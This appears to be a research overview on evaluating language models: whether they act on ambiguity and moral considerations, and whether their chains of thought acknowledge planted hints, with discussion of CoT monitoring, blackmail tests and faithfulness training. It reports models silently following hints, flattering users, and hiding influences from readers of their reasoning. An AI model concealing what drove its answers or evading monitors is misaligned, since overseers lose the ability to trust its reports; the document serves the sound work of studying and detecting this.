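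An evaluator could give the correct diagnosis to both the model and a program that calculates the best orders, and count against the model only the shortages that the program avoids. For ambiguous questions, the evaluator could have the model choose between a reply that answers and one that asks for clarification, as with the two finished Paris plans.

Finally, a model may recognise that a question is ambiguous and still have good reason to answer it. Asking takes the user's time, and the most likely interpretation is often the right one. People make the same choice. In the building task that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) analysed, human builders rarely asked about ambiguous instructions and usually acted on their best guess. One builder later found that much of the work had to be mirrored.

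Su and Cardie blame training that rewards helpful-looking answers, but they didn't vary how easy it was to ask for clarification or how much a wrong guess mattered. They could have told the model that the user was there to reply and that a wrong guess would have serious consequences. If it then asked more often about ambiguous questions but not clear ones, it would have been able to act on the ambiguity all along. If it asked more often about both, the prompt would only have made it more inclined to ask. If it still didn't ask, even about questions it reliably judged ambiguous, the drawbacks of asking would be a poor explanation, and the case for a knowing–doing gap would be much stronger.

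## Moral considerations: noticed, applied or merely listed

An animal, or a neighbour who isn't in the conversation, can't correct the model the way a user can when it misreads an ambiguous question, so their interests may depend on what the model considers on its own.

Suppose a user writes: "My new robot mower can run by day or at night. I'd like to run it at night so the kids can use the garden. Good idea?" Hedgehogs come out at night, and a mower can injure them. The model may not notice this. It may mention the hedgehogs but give them no weight. Or it may give them some weight, but not enough to change its advice. The reply shows whether the model mentioned hedgehogs, but to find out whether they had any weight, the evaluator has to change the case and see what happens to the advice.

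*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., 2026) draws a related distinction between *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that recommends daytime mowing to everyone performs well in this case, but it doesn't base its advice on the danger to hedgehogs.

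Saying that a model answered "on the basis of" a moral consideration is a claim about counterfactual contribution, and a thoughtful-sounding explanation doesn't prove it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises Haas and colleagues' worry as a *facsimile problem*, in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some people reserve "moral competence" for agents that can be motivated by concern for others, which is a stronger sense than any of the tests below requires.

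### Facts that a vignette has already picked out

Many tests of moral reasoning use vignettes like this one. Emma reviews gadgets online, and a company has sent her a product that she finds poor and potentially harmful to users. Should she criticise it publicly, or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company?

The vignette names both of the main considerations. A model that mentions harm to users is repeating the prompt, so the vignette tests what the model does with a consideration it has been given. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) calls supplying considerations in this way *pre-highlighting*. Vignette writers keep the details that matter and leave out irrelevant ones, such as the weather. They use verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and they end with a choice. Even without those signals, readers assume that a detail is there for a reason.

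Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this helps models. In the first, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published vignettes, including Emma's. The second used 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details and less loaded language. In one, a man from a cat rescue visits a home to see if it is suitable for a cat. The text mentions recent rain, a passing train, cluttered floors and three thin children with holes in their clothes. He rejects the home, and his boss instructs him not to tell anyone what he saw. The scenario never says that the children may need help.

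Nearly 600 raters in each experiment compared pairs of answers on five dimensions:

- identifying the morally relevant features
- weighting them
- giving reasons why they matter
- reaching an overall conclusion
- identifying what further information would help

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns such comparisons into a score β for each system. Human answers have a score of zero, so the chance that a rater prefers a system's answer to the human one is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>).

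On the published vignettes, four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a β of 0.33, or a 58% chance of beating a human answer. On the new scenarios, no model beat the human answers and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which lowered its chance of winning from 53% to 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighting the features, but no model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

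The pair of experiments is less like a natural experiment than MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, from the lab behind the study, suggests, because the scenarios, respondents and raters all changed between the two. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer. Some of the reversal could therefore come from better human answers the second time, or from published vignettes in the models' training data. Testing the same new vignettes with and without irrelevant details would isolate the effect of those details.

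Kilov and colleagues also conclude that the models reasoned well once they had the relevant features. But in the second experiment, each system chose its own features and gave reasons for them, so a proper test of ability would give every system the same list.

Neither experiment measured availability, because the prompt asked for up to five morally relevant features. That request is a hint to look for them, like telling Gick and Holyoak's students that one of the stories might help. Even the new scenarios sometimes point to the answer. In one, a grandmother serves octopus at her birthday dinner to Julian, who has just read a book about octopus intelligence. A neutral version would leave out the book and ask how Julian should respond to the dish.

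### Points for each consideration

*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring availability, because its prompt asks only for reasoning and a decision. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts for what good reasoning should include or avoid. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and another model judges whether the reasoning meets it.

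According to the paper's description, a response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. The printed formula doesn't quite match, since read literally it would raise the score for meeting a negative criterion. The calculation below follows the description:

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

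The paper prints one full set of criteria, for a dilemma about whether a climbing team in the Himalayas should continue to a nearby summit. The team could collect valuable medical data there, but Alex, its most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness.

The 20 criteria are worth 51 points in total, ignoring the minus signs. A response can meet 15 of them, worth 37 points, by raising or discussing the right considerations. It gets 6 more points for avoiding two bad statements, such as a recommendation to leave Alex behind, and 3 for a clear conclusion. Only the last two criteria, worth 5 points, concern whether the conclusion fits the considerations. A response could therefore discuss everything, announce a decision without justifying it, and still score 46 out of 51, or 90%.

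Some of the criteria also give credit for repeating what is already in the scenario, such as the risk to the team's funding and reputation if it turns back. Others require the model to add something. One gives 3 points for realising that if the strongest climber is ill, the others may be in danger too. To measure availability, an evaluator should count only considerations that aren't in the scenario.

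Experts tested the criteria by writing high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55. This is a strength in a test of contested questions, where good reasoning can lead either way. But it also means that a high score is of little use for predicting which decision a model will reach, or for telling whether the considerations it raised affected that decision.

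On average, the reasoning of 14 models met 53% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 48% of those for integrating them. Identification scores ranged from 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for Qwen3-235B. But developers of closed models such as Gemini usually release only summaries of the reasoning, so a low score may reflect what the summary left out. Reasoning scores also correlated only weakly with final-answer scores (0.21, not statistically significant), so a consideration in the reasoning may not appear in the final answer.

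### The same advice without the hedgehogs

Suppose a model answers the mower question by listing eight considerations: noise, dew on the grass, battery life, theft, the children's games, wear on the lawn, poor light for the mower's camera, and hedgehogs. It recommends mowing at night. The evaluator then changes "garden" to "fourth-floor roof terrace", which hedgehogs can't reach. The model drops hedgehogs from the list and still recommends mowing at night.

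Now suppose the evaluator runs each version 100 times, with these invented results:

| | Mentions hedgehogs (garden) | Recommends daytime (garden) | Recommends daytime (terrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 10 | 9 |
| Model B | 40 | 45 | 9 |

Model A mentions hedgehogs more than twice as often as Model B, so it would do better on a test that rewards mentions. But Model B protects far more hedgehogs. The garden raises Model B's rate of daytime recommendations by 36 points, compared with only 1 point for Model A. This increase is the selectivity measured in the car wash study.

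Model A may still give the hedgehogs some weight, but less than it gives the children's games. To check, the evaluator can make the decision closer in both versions, for instance by saying that the children rarely play on the grass. If Model A then recommends daytime more often for the garden than for the terrace, the hedgehogs have some weight. If its advice stays the same however close the decision is, it probably mentions the hedgehogs without giving them any weight.

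Kilov and colleagues asked each system to divide 100 points among the features it had identified, and an evaluator could check those weights in the same way. A model that gives hedgehogs 40 points should change its advice when they are no longer at risk and the other reasons are evenly balanced. To find out whether the sentence about hedgehogs itself affects the advice, the evaluator would need a separate test that removes that sentence from the model's reasoning.

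### Animals that nobody mentioned

Two recent benchmarks test whether models consider animal welfare when the user hasn't raised it. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) put seven models through about 1,088 conversations each. In one conversation, the user asks whether citrus-spray bark collars are all much the same, and a judge model scores how well the reply raises the dog's welfare. The user then asks about welfare directly and argues against the model's answer for three turns.

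Four of the seven models ranked differently for bringing up welfare than for sticking to their position. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was fifth at bringing it up and last at sticking to its position. But a model that defends a position may not act on it. For example, it could defend hedgehogs' welfare for three turns and still recommend mowing at night, when hedgehogs are active.

The scores for raising welfare are usable but rough. Human reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.61 with the judge's on a sample of 40 conversations. Claude also generated the scenarios, which may favour Claude models.

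*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) scored what models did instead of what they wrote. Ten models acted as travel agents with search and booking tools. For example, a user might ask for an authentic cultural experience in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided animal exploitation in 64.7% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 in 19%. Choosing at random would have avoided it in 65%.

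Random choice is a poor baseline here because the researchers, as they acknowledge, wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to the request. A competent agent with no view on animals would therefore choose it more often than chance. A better comparison would replace the bullfight with an equally close match that involves no animals. If models booked that show in 85% of runs and the bullfight in 80%, animal welfare would have changed only 5 bookings in 100.

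In a second condition, the models worked for a company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved and passes over the others. The share of runs that avoided exploitation rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, averaging 48. Brazilek and colleagues infer that the models could already reason about welfare but didn't do so by default. Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues add in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* (2026) that the models can identify the welfare problems with bullfighting when asked directly.

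The models can avoid the harmful options. But the new prompt mentions animals and also describes what the company does about them, so some of the gain may come from following instructions, as Brazilek and colleagues concede. An evaluator could measure ability alone by adding a sentence about what happens to the bulls and comparing its effect with that of a filler sentence about the building.

The results also varied widely between scenarios. The ten models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii in 83% of runs, but a marine park in Orlando in only 1%. A model's overall score for "animal welfare" therefore depends heavily on which activities the evaluator includes.

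### Why listing pays, and when it helps

Suppose a consideration has a probability q of being relevant. A scorer gives c points for mentioning it if it is relevant and deducts d points if it isn't. Mentioning it pays on average whenever

qc > (1 − q)d

If the scorer deducts nothing for irrelevant points, mentioning even a far-fetched consideration raises the expected score, so a model trained on that score would have a reason to list everything. If a relevant mention earns 2 points and an irrelevant one loses 1, a mention raises the expected score only when the consideration has more than a one-in-three chance of being relevant.

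Fewer than one in ten of MoReBench's criteria have negative weights, and no criterion in the Himalayan example penalises irrelevant points. On similar tests, wordier models tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion, so MoReBench also reports scores adjusted for length. The largest model in each family came first in none of five families before the adjustment and in four after it. But the adjustment penalises a useful sentence as much as an irrelevant one of the same length.

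Luong and colleagues penalise irrelevance more directly, by marking down a model that lectures about welfare when the user asks how to season chicken soup. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a model trained to give weight to animal suffering still answered unrelated coding and science questions normally. So a model can learn to raise a consideration without raising it everywhere. However, that model learned from example responses rather than from a reward for each mention.

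Another option is to give no credit for the mention. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses pairs of finished answers that share most of their vocabulary about animals. One answer concludes in favour of animal welfare, while the other acknowledges the concern but concludes otherwise. A preference between them therefore reflects the conclusion more than the vocabulary.

Listing can still be useful when the model is giving advice. If the model mentions hedgehogs but recommends mowing at night, a user who had never thought about them may decide to mow by day. On a contested moral question, it may be better for the model to inform users and let them weigh the considerations than to apply its own weights. MoReBench's instructions allow for this, since some criteria accept an answer that explains the trade-offs without choosing a side.

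The benefit depends on users noticing the point, which is less likely if it comes last in a list of eight. Evaluators could test this by showing people the reply with and without the point about hedgehogs and comparing their decisions. Listing helps much less when the model acts for the user, because a note about the bulls is little use once the model has bought the tickets.

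## Hints that change an answer without being mentioned

A consideration can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%.

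Changing the older applicant's gender raised their chances by 44 points. The explanations mostly credited skills and personality, and often age, but none credited gender.

### The paired design

To study such cases, researchers add a consideration to the prompt themselves. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, records the model's answer, and then asks the question again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the evaluator keeps the pair of responses and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. The *acknowledgement rate* is the share of kept pairs in which it does.

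Comparing the model's answers with and without the hint tests whether the hint contributed, and reading the reasoning tests whether the model mentioned it. The hint's availability doesn't need testing, because the evaluator put the hint in the prompt.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted biases such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The biases changed the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

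Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the design to models trained to reason, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six hints:

- The user says which answer they favour.
- The conversation contains an earlier reply in which the model seems to have chosen that answer.
- A black square marks the right option in ten worked examples, then marks the hinted option in the real question.
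- A block of data about the question lists the answer.
- A piece of grading code accepts only that answer.
- A message says that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, and gives the answer.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When Chen and colleagues' training increased the models' use of hints, the models mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

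### Allowing for chance

Models sometimes change their answers at random. If a model switches to the hinted option by chance, the hint didn't cause the change, so counting the case as a failure to mention the hint makes the measured acknowledgment rate too low. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a random switch is equally likely to land on any of the other options.

Suppose an evaluator adds hints to 200 questions with four options each. The model switches to the hinted option on 50 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 20. Those 20 switches work out at 10 per option, so about 10 of the 50 switches to the hinted option were probably random too. The hint accounts for the other 40, or 80%. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 cases, the raw rate is 12/50, or 24%. The corrected rate is

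0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30

which is the same as 12 out of 40. Luo and colleagues use a correction of this form, capped at 100%, and report rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B.

The equal-chance assumption fails when the hint is correct, because a model that got a question wrong is more likely to switch to the right answer than to another wrong one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, demonstrated this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same science questions twice without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time.

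Suppose that correct hints moved 36 of those 52 answers to the right option and 6 to other wrong options, and that the reasoning acknowledged the hint 10 times. The usual correction subtracts 3 random switches from the 36, which gives an acknowledgement rate of 10/33, or 30%. Subtracting instead the 16 answers that would have become right anyway gives 10/20, or 50%.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed this in a replication titled *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*. The researchers took the questions each model had got wrong, asked each one five times without a hint, and dropped any that the model got right even once. This removed about 41% of the questions and raised the acknowledgement rate for correct hints in almost every model. A simpler solution is to use only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly by itself. *CRoS* (2026)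 does this and also replaces the multiple-choice options with open-ended questions, so a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### Newer models, different judges

In Redwood's replication, all 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, followed wrong hints at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the black square to a wrong answer on 24% of the questions where it could have done so. These results conflict with Anthropic's claim, in the system cards it publishes with new models, that this kind of test had stopped working because recent Claude models hardly used the hints.

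The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely acknowledged the hints. But OpenAI releases only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements.

Young tested 12 open models, whose full reasoning is visible, on 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the hinted option. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

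Young scored the same cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the rest to three AI judges. The table shows the percentage acknowledged for each type of hint.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
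| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data listing the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer the grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate by one method and the highest by the other. A model can write that the professor believes the answer is B and then argue for B as if it had reached that answer independently. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint may not.

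The choice of judge may also explain why DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% for Chen and colleagues and 74.8% for Young, although Young also used more explicit hints. When Redwood's researchers gave the same R1 transcripts to two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgements than Claude 3 Opus, whose figure was close to the one Chen and colleagues published. Neither judge is known to be right, so an acknowledgement rate means little unless the evaluator also publishes the judge's instructions.

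The judge's verdict also depends on whether it reads the chain of thought or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

### Hints that take some working out

A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning. METR argues that simple hints are therefore a poor guide to dangerous behaviour such as planning sabotage, which probably requires extended reasoning. It tested clues that models couldn't use without writing out some of the work. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002.

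METR used difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. To measure how much a clue depended on written reasoning, METR asked the model for the clue's answer without any working. If the model was right at most 1% of the time, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B produced 21,272 runs with clues of this kind. METR found only three runs in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue, and it wasn't sure about those.

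This standard is more lenient than the one Chen and colleagues used. If the clue is 7 + 8 × 2 and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7, it passes METR's test because the steps are visible, but it would fail a test of whether it acknowledged the clue. By that stricter test, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR's result therefore shows that the working appears in the text, which is useful to someone watching for a plan, but not that the model honestly reports where the plan came from.

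METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. Even for the simplest clues, it identified about 99%. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the clue can still show that the model used it, for instance by reaching the answer to a very hard problem without a proper derivation.

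The detector's 96.2% true negative rate would be a problem if clue use were rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs used a clue, the detector would flag all or nearly all of those 10, but also about 38 runs that didn't use one. The runs with clues also had harder problems than the runs without, and METR had to prompt the models heavily to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Both differences may have made detection easier.

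Dhoot (2026), in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested the same idea on 11 newer models, following a design that Emmons and colleagues had used only on Gemini models. A complex hint might give the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to C.

Every model followed simple hints without mentioning them more often than it chose the same answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, but the later version of the paper, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), reports a clear exception of 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B.

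Part of the contrast may come from the scoring. For a simple hint, the judge looked for reasoning that attributed the answer to the hint, but for a complex hint, reasoning that worked out the letter was enough. Dhoot also found that what counts as complex depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, and most of the others couldn't. As models improve, they will need to write out their working for fewer hints. In these tests, models usually wrote it out even when they didn't need to, but they may not continue to do so.

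### Training models to reveal what changed their answer

Asking a model to disregard hints can make it less likely to acknowledge them. When Luo and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to ignore the user's opinion and decide on the evidence, its acknowledgement rate fell from 22.5% to 1.9%.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the model instead. Their method rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would have answered to a different prompt. With hints, it works like this:

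1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and answers it again without the hint.
2. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer from the hinted run, and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes a positive example for training.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and tries up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. The original becomes a negative example.
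5. The researchers train the model on both kinds of example and repeat the process for up to six rounds.

The method doesn't discourage the model from following hints. In one test, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed and called the matter minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before.

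A model could game a simple acknowledgement rate by blaming the hint every time. Hase and Potts therefore score the simulator on two things: how often it detects influence when there was some (recall), and how often it correctly finds none (specificity). They combine the two as

G = √(recall × specificity)

so reasoning that always blames the hint scores zero. Training raised G by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while the simulator wrongly reported influence in fewer than 3% of the cases without any. The model had therefore learned to tell the two kinds of case apart, and it did so for hints that weren't used in training as well.

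The gains were much smaller when the second prompt was a related question, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. There was no improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on hints didn't carry over to these related questions either.

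Training also helped little with hints against an option. It raised Qwen3-235B's G from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The training seems to teach models to report certain kinds of influence, so an evaluator can't assume that a trained model will report other kinds.

Luo and colleagues change the prompt rather than the model. A helper model deletes everything in the prompt that the original model didn't give as a reason for its answer, then asks the shortened question again, so an unmentioned hint can no longer affect the answer. This works well for irrelevant details, such as gender in the nursing example, but it could do harm when the unmentioned detail was a good reason for the answer. If a model avoided the Louvre because it closes on Tuesdays but didn't say so, the helper might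 delete "Tuesday" from the request, and the new plan could start at the Louvre.

### What silence is worth

The acknowledgement rate is how often a model's chain of thought mentions a consideration that affected its answer. The higher this rate, the more strongly a consideration's absence from the chain of thought suggests that it played no part.

Suppose a hint changes the answer in 200 of 1,000 runs, and the model acknowledges it in 50 of those 200 and in none of the others. The hint then changed the answer in 150 of the 950 runs without an acknowledgment, or 16%. The evaluator would have estimated 20% before reading any reasoning, so the lack of an acknowledgment lowers the estimate only slightly. If using the hint requires written working, and the model shows that working in 198 of the 200 runs, the hint changed the answer in only 2 of the 802 runs without it, or about 0.2%.

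A consideration's absence from the written reasoning is therefore good evidence against its use only if the model couldn't have used it without writing it down. A model can use an applicant's gender or a user's preferred answer without writing out any steps, and perhaps the same is true of a suspicion that the prompt is a test. METR itself expects that reasoning may not reveal simple behaviour of this kind.

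An unmentioned hint can also change the answer by changing which arguments the model writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports evidence of this, and concludes that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. The written arguments may have produced the answer, which researchers can check by deleting and resampling them. But an evaluator who wants to know why the model wrote those arguments would still not learn about the hint from reading them.

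### Planted hints and a model's own considerations

The 25% disclosure rate is for planted hints and may not hold for other influences on a model's answer. It varies even among planted hints. Young cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Redwood's replication, all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones.

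Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on where it finds the hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's views, either in the user's message or through a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. One question, for example, was about a county vote on resettling refugees. When the answer matched the user's views, every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring the answer if the information had come from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

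Some of those answers may have matched by coincidence. Each question had two sides, the information pointed to each side equally often, and only 43 to 58% of answers matched. A model that ignored the information and always took the same side would have matched about half the time and had nothing to disclose. The comparison still shows that a disclosure rate measured on hints in the user's message can be far higher than the rate for an agent that reads someone's email.

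Considerations that a model raises itself differ even more from planted hints, because they come from training and the prompt contains no sentence to remove. If the evaluator finds them by reading the reasoning, the acknowledgement rate is 100% by definition, because unmentioned ones are never counted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints, though in a fairly low percentage of responses. In the nursing example, however, the explanations never acknowledged gender. The acknowledgement rate for a model's own considerations could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for hints.

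An evaluator can change the underlying fact to estimate how much of its effect doesn't depend on a written mention. In the invented Paris runs, 30 of 100 plans avoided the Louvre on Tuesday, and written mentions of the closing day accounted for 10 of them. Suppose only 5 of 100 plans avoid the Louvre when the visit is on Thursday. If nothing else relevant differs between the two days, the closing day accounts for 25 plans, and its effect on 15 of those didn't depend on a written mention.

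## Written reasoning steps: which ones the answer depends on

A consideration that a model writes down may have shaped its answer, or the model might have given the same answer without writing it.

Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of the prompt, had the model continue once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. They measured a group's effect as the average of

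P(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | text before the sentence)

Reasoning chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. An evaluator who only counted which sentences accompany a "no" would have ranked it near the top. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that most increased the chance of a rejection.

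### Four ways to intervene on a step

Suppose the reasoning for the Paris trip reads: "The Louvre is closed on Tuesdays. So we start at the Musée d'Orsay. Lunch can be nearby." An evaluator can test the first sentence in four ways.

| Intervention | What stays the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the step and keep the rest | All the other text, before and after | Later steps already contain its result, or the gap makes the text odd |
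| Corrupt the step and let the model continue | The text before the step | The model corrects the error, or reacts to the contradiction |
| Replace the step with another the model might have written, and regenerate the rest | The text before the step | The content comes back, or the replacement has an effect of its own |
| Patch the activations beneath the step | All the text so far | Part of the original signal survives elsewhere, or the foreign activations disrupt the model |

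Deleting the sentence would probably change little here, since the next sentence still reflects the closing day. Replacing it avoids this problem, but compares the sentence with whatever the model would have written instead. If the earlier text makes the sentence almost inevitable, the measured effect is small even though the plan relies on it.

The results of corruption are the easiest to misread. The evaluator changes the first sentence to "The Louvre is open on Tuesdays" and has the model continue. The model may write "Wait, that's wrong" and carry on as before, which makes an important step look unimportant. Or the contradiction may confuse the model, so that the plan changes for reasons unrelated to when the museum is open.

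In blackmail tests by Macar and colleagues, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail shifted the plan in the nearby text in 64.7% of cases, almost as often as sentences the model had generated itself (67.4%). But the handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, so the model seems to have departed from its original plan briefly and then returned to it.

The evaluator can test whether an edit's content changed the answer by choosing an edit that should lead to a particular new answer. If the first sentence becomes "The Musée d'Orsay is closed on Tuesdays", a model that uses it should drop the Musée d'Orsay. Some other change to the plan, such as moving lunch, is no evidence that the model used the sentence. The evaluator can also make an equally odd edit to the sentence about lunch, to measure how often oddness alone changes the choice of museum.

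### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a step and supplying one measure different things. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate them. The *probability of sufficiency* applies to cases where the answer was wrong:

PS = P(right once the reasoning is supplied | wrong without it)

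The *probability of necessity* applies to cases where the answer was right:

PN = P(wrong once the step is replaced and the rest regenerated | right with it)

Supplying a consideration therefore gives evidence about whether it is sufficient, and removing it gives evidence about whether it is necessary. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the chance that the answer is right with the step and wrong without it.

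In the invented Paris example, 20 runs mentioned the closing day. Of their plans, 18 were right, and 8 were right after the evaluator removed the mention. If those 8 were all among the original 18, then 10 of the 18 right plans depended on the mention, so PN, the share that depended on it, is 56%. But the removal could also have turned the two wrong plans into right ones. Then 12 of the 18 depended on the mention and PN is 67%, and the evaluator can't tell from the totals alone which case occurred.

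The neutral prompt gave 70 wrong plans in 100, and supplying the closing day raised the number of right plans from 30 to 90. At least 60 of the 70 wrong plans would therefore have been right if the prompt had included the closing day, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is at least 86%. However, the evaluator supplied this sentence in the prompt, and it may work differently from one that the model writes halfway through its reasoning.

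Yu and colleagues define sufficiency for a whole chain of thought and necessity for one step. They also keep only chains that lead to the right answer, and assume that these would do so every time. Under that assumption PNS equals PN, so their combined score measures only necessity. They estimate it by replacing a step k times, having the model continue, and checking each continuation with a second model:

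score = 1 − (share of continuations that pass)

If 6 of 10 continuations pass, the step scores 0.4. The checking model also judges whether the reasoning is coherent, so a step can get a high score because replacing it led to muddled text, even if the final answer was still right.

The choice of replacement matters at least as much. The definition of necessity uses an incorrect or corrupted version of the step, while the estimate is described as removing the step's content. In the Louvre example, replacing the step with "The Louvre is open on Tuesdays" measures the harm done by a false statement, while replacing it with "They may want an early lunch" measures the effect of losing a true one. A model that would never have considered the closing day, but tends to suggest smaller museums anyway, could fail with the first replacement and succeed with the second.

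### Two reasons for the same answer

Now suppose the model gives two reasons for avoiding the Louvre: it is closed on Tuesdays, and it is too big to see in the one morning the parents have. Either reason is enough by itself. The evaluator deletes one or both, along with any later text that depends on them, and generates 100 plans for each version. The counts in this example are invented.

| Reasons left in the chain | Plans that avoid the Louvre |
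|---|---|
| Both | 96 |
| Only the closing day | 94 |
| Only the short morning | 95 |
| Neither | 15 |

Deleting the closing day makes 1 more plan go wrong and deleting the short morning makes 2 more go wrong, so each reason seems to have little effect. Deleting both makes 81 more go wrong. The answer is *overdetermined*, meaning that more than one sufficient cause is present. The closing day has a necessity of about 1%, but its sufficiency is at least 93%, because adding it when neither reason is present corrects at least 79 of the 85 plans that would otherwise go wrong.

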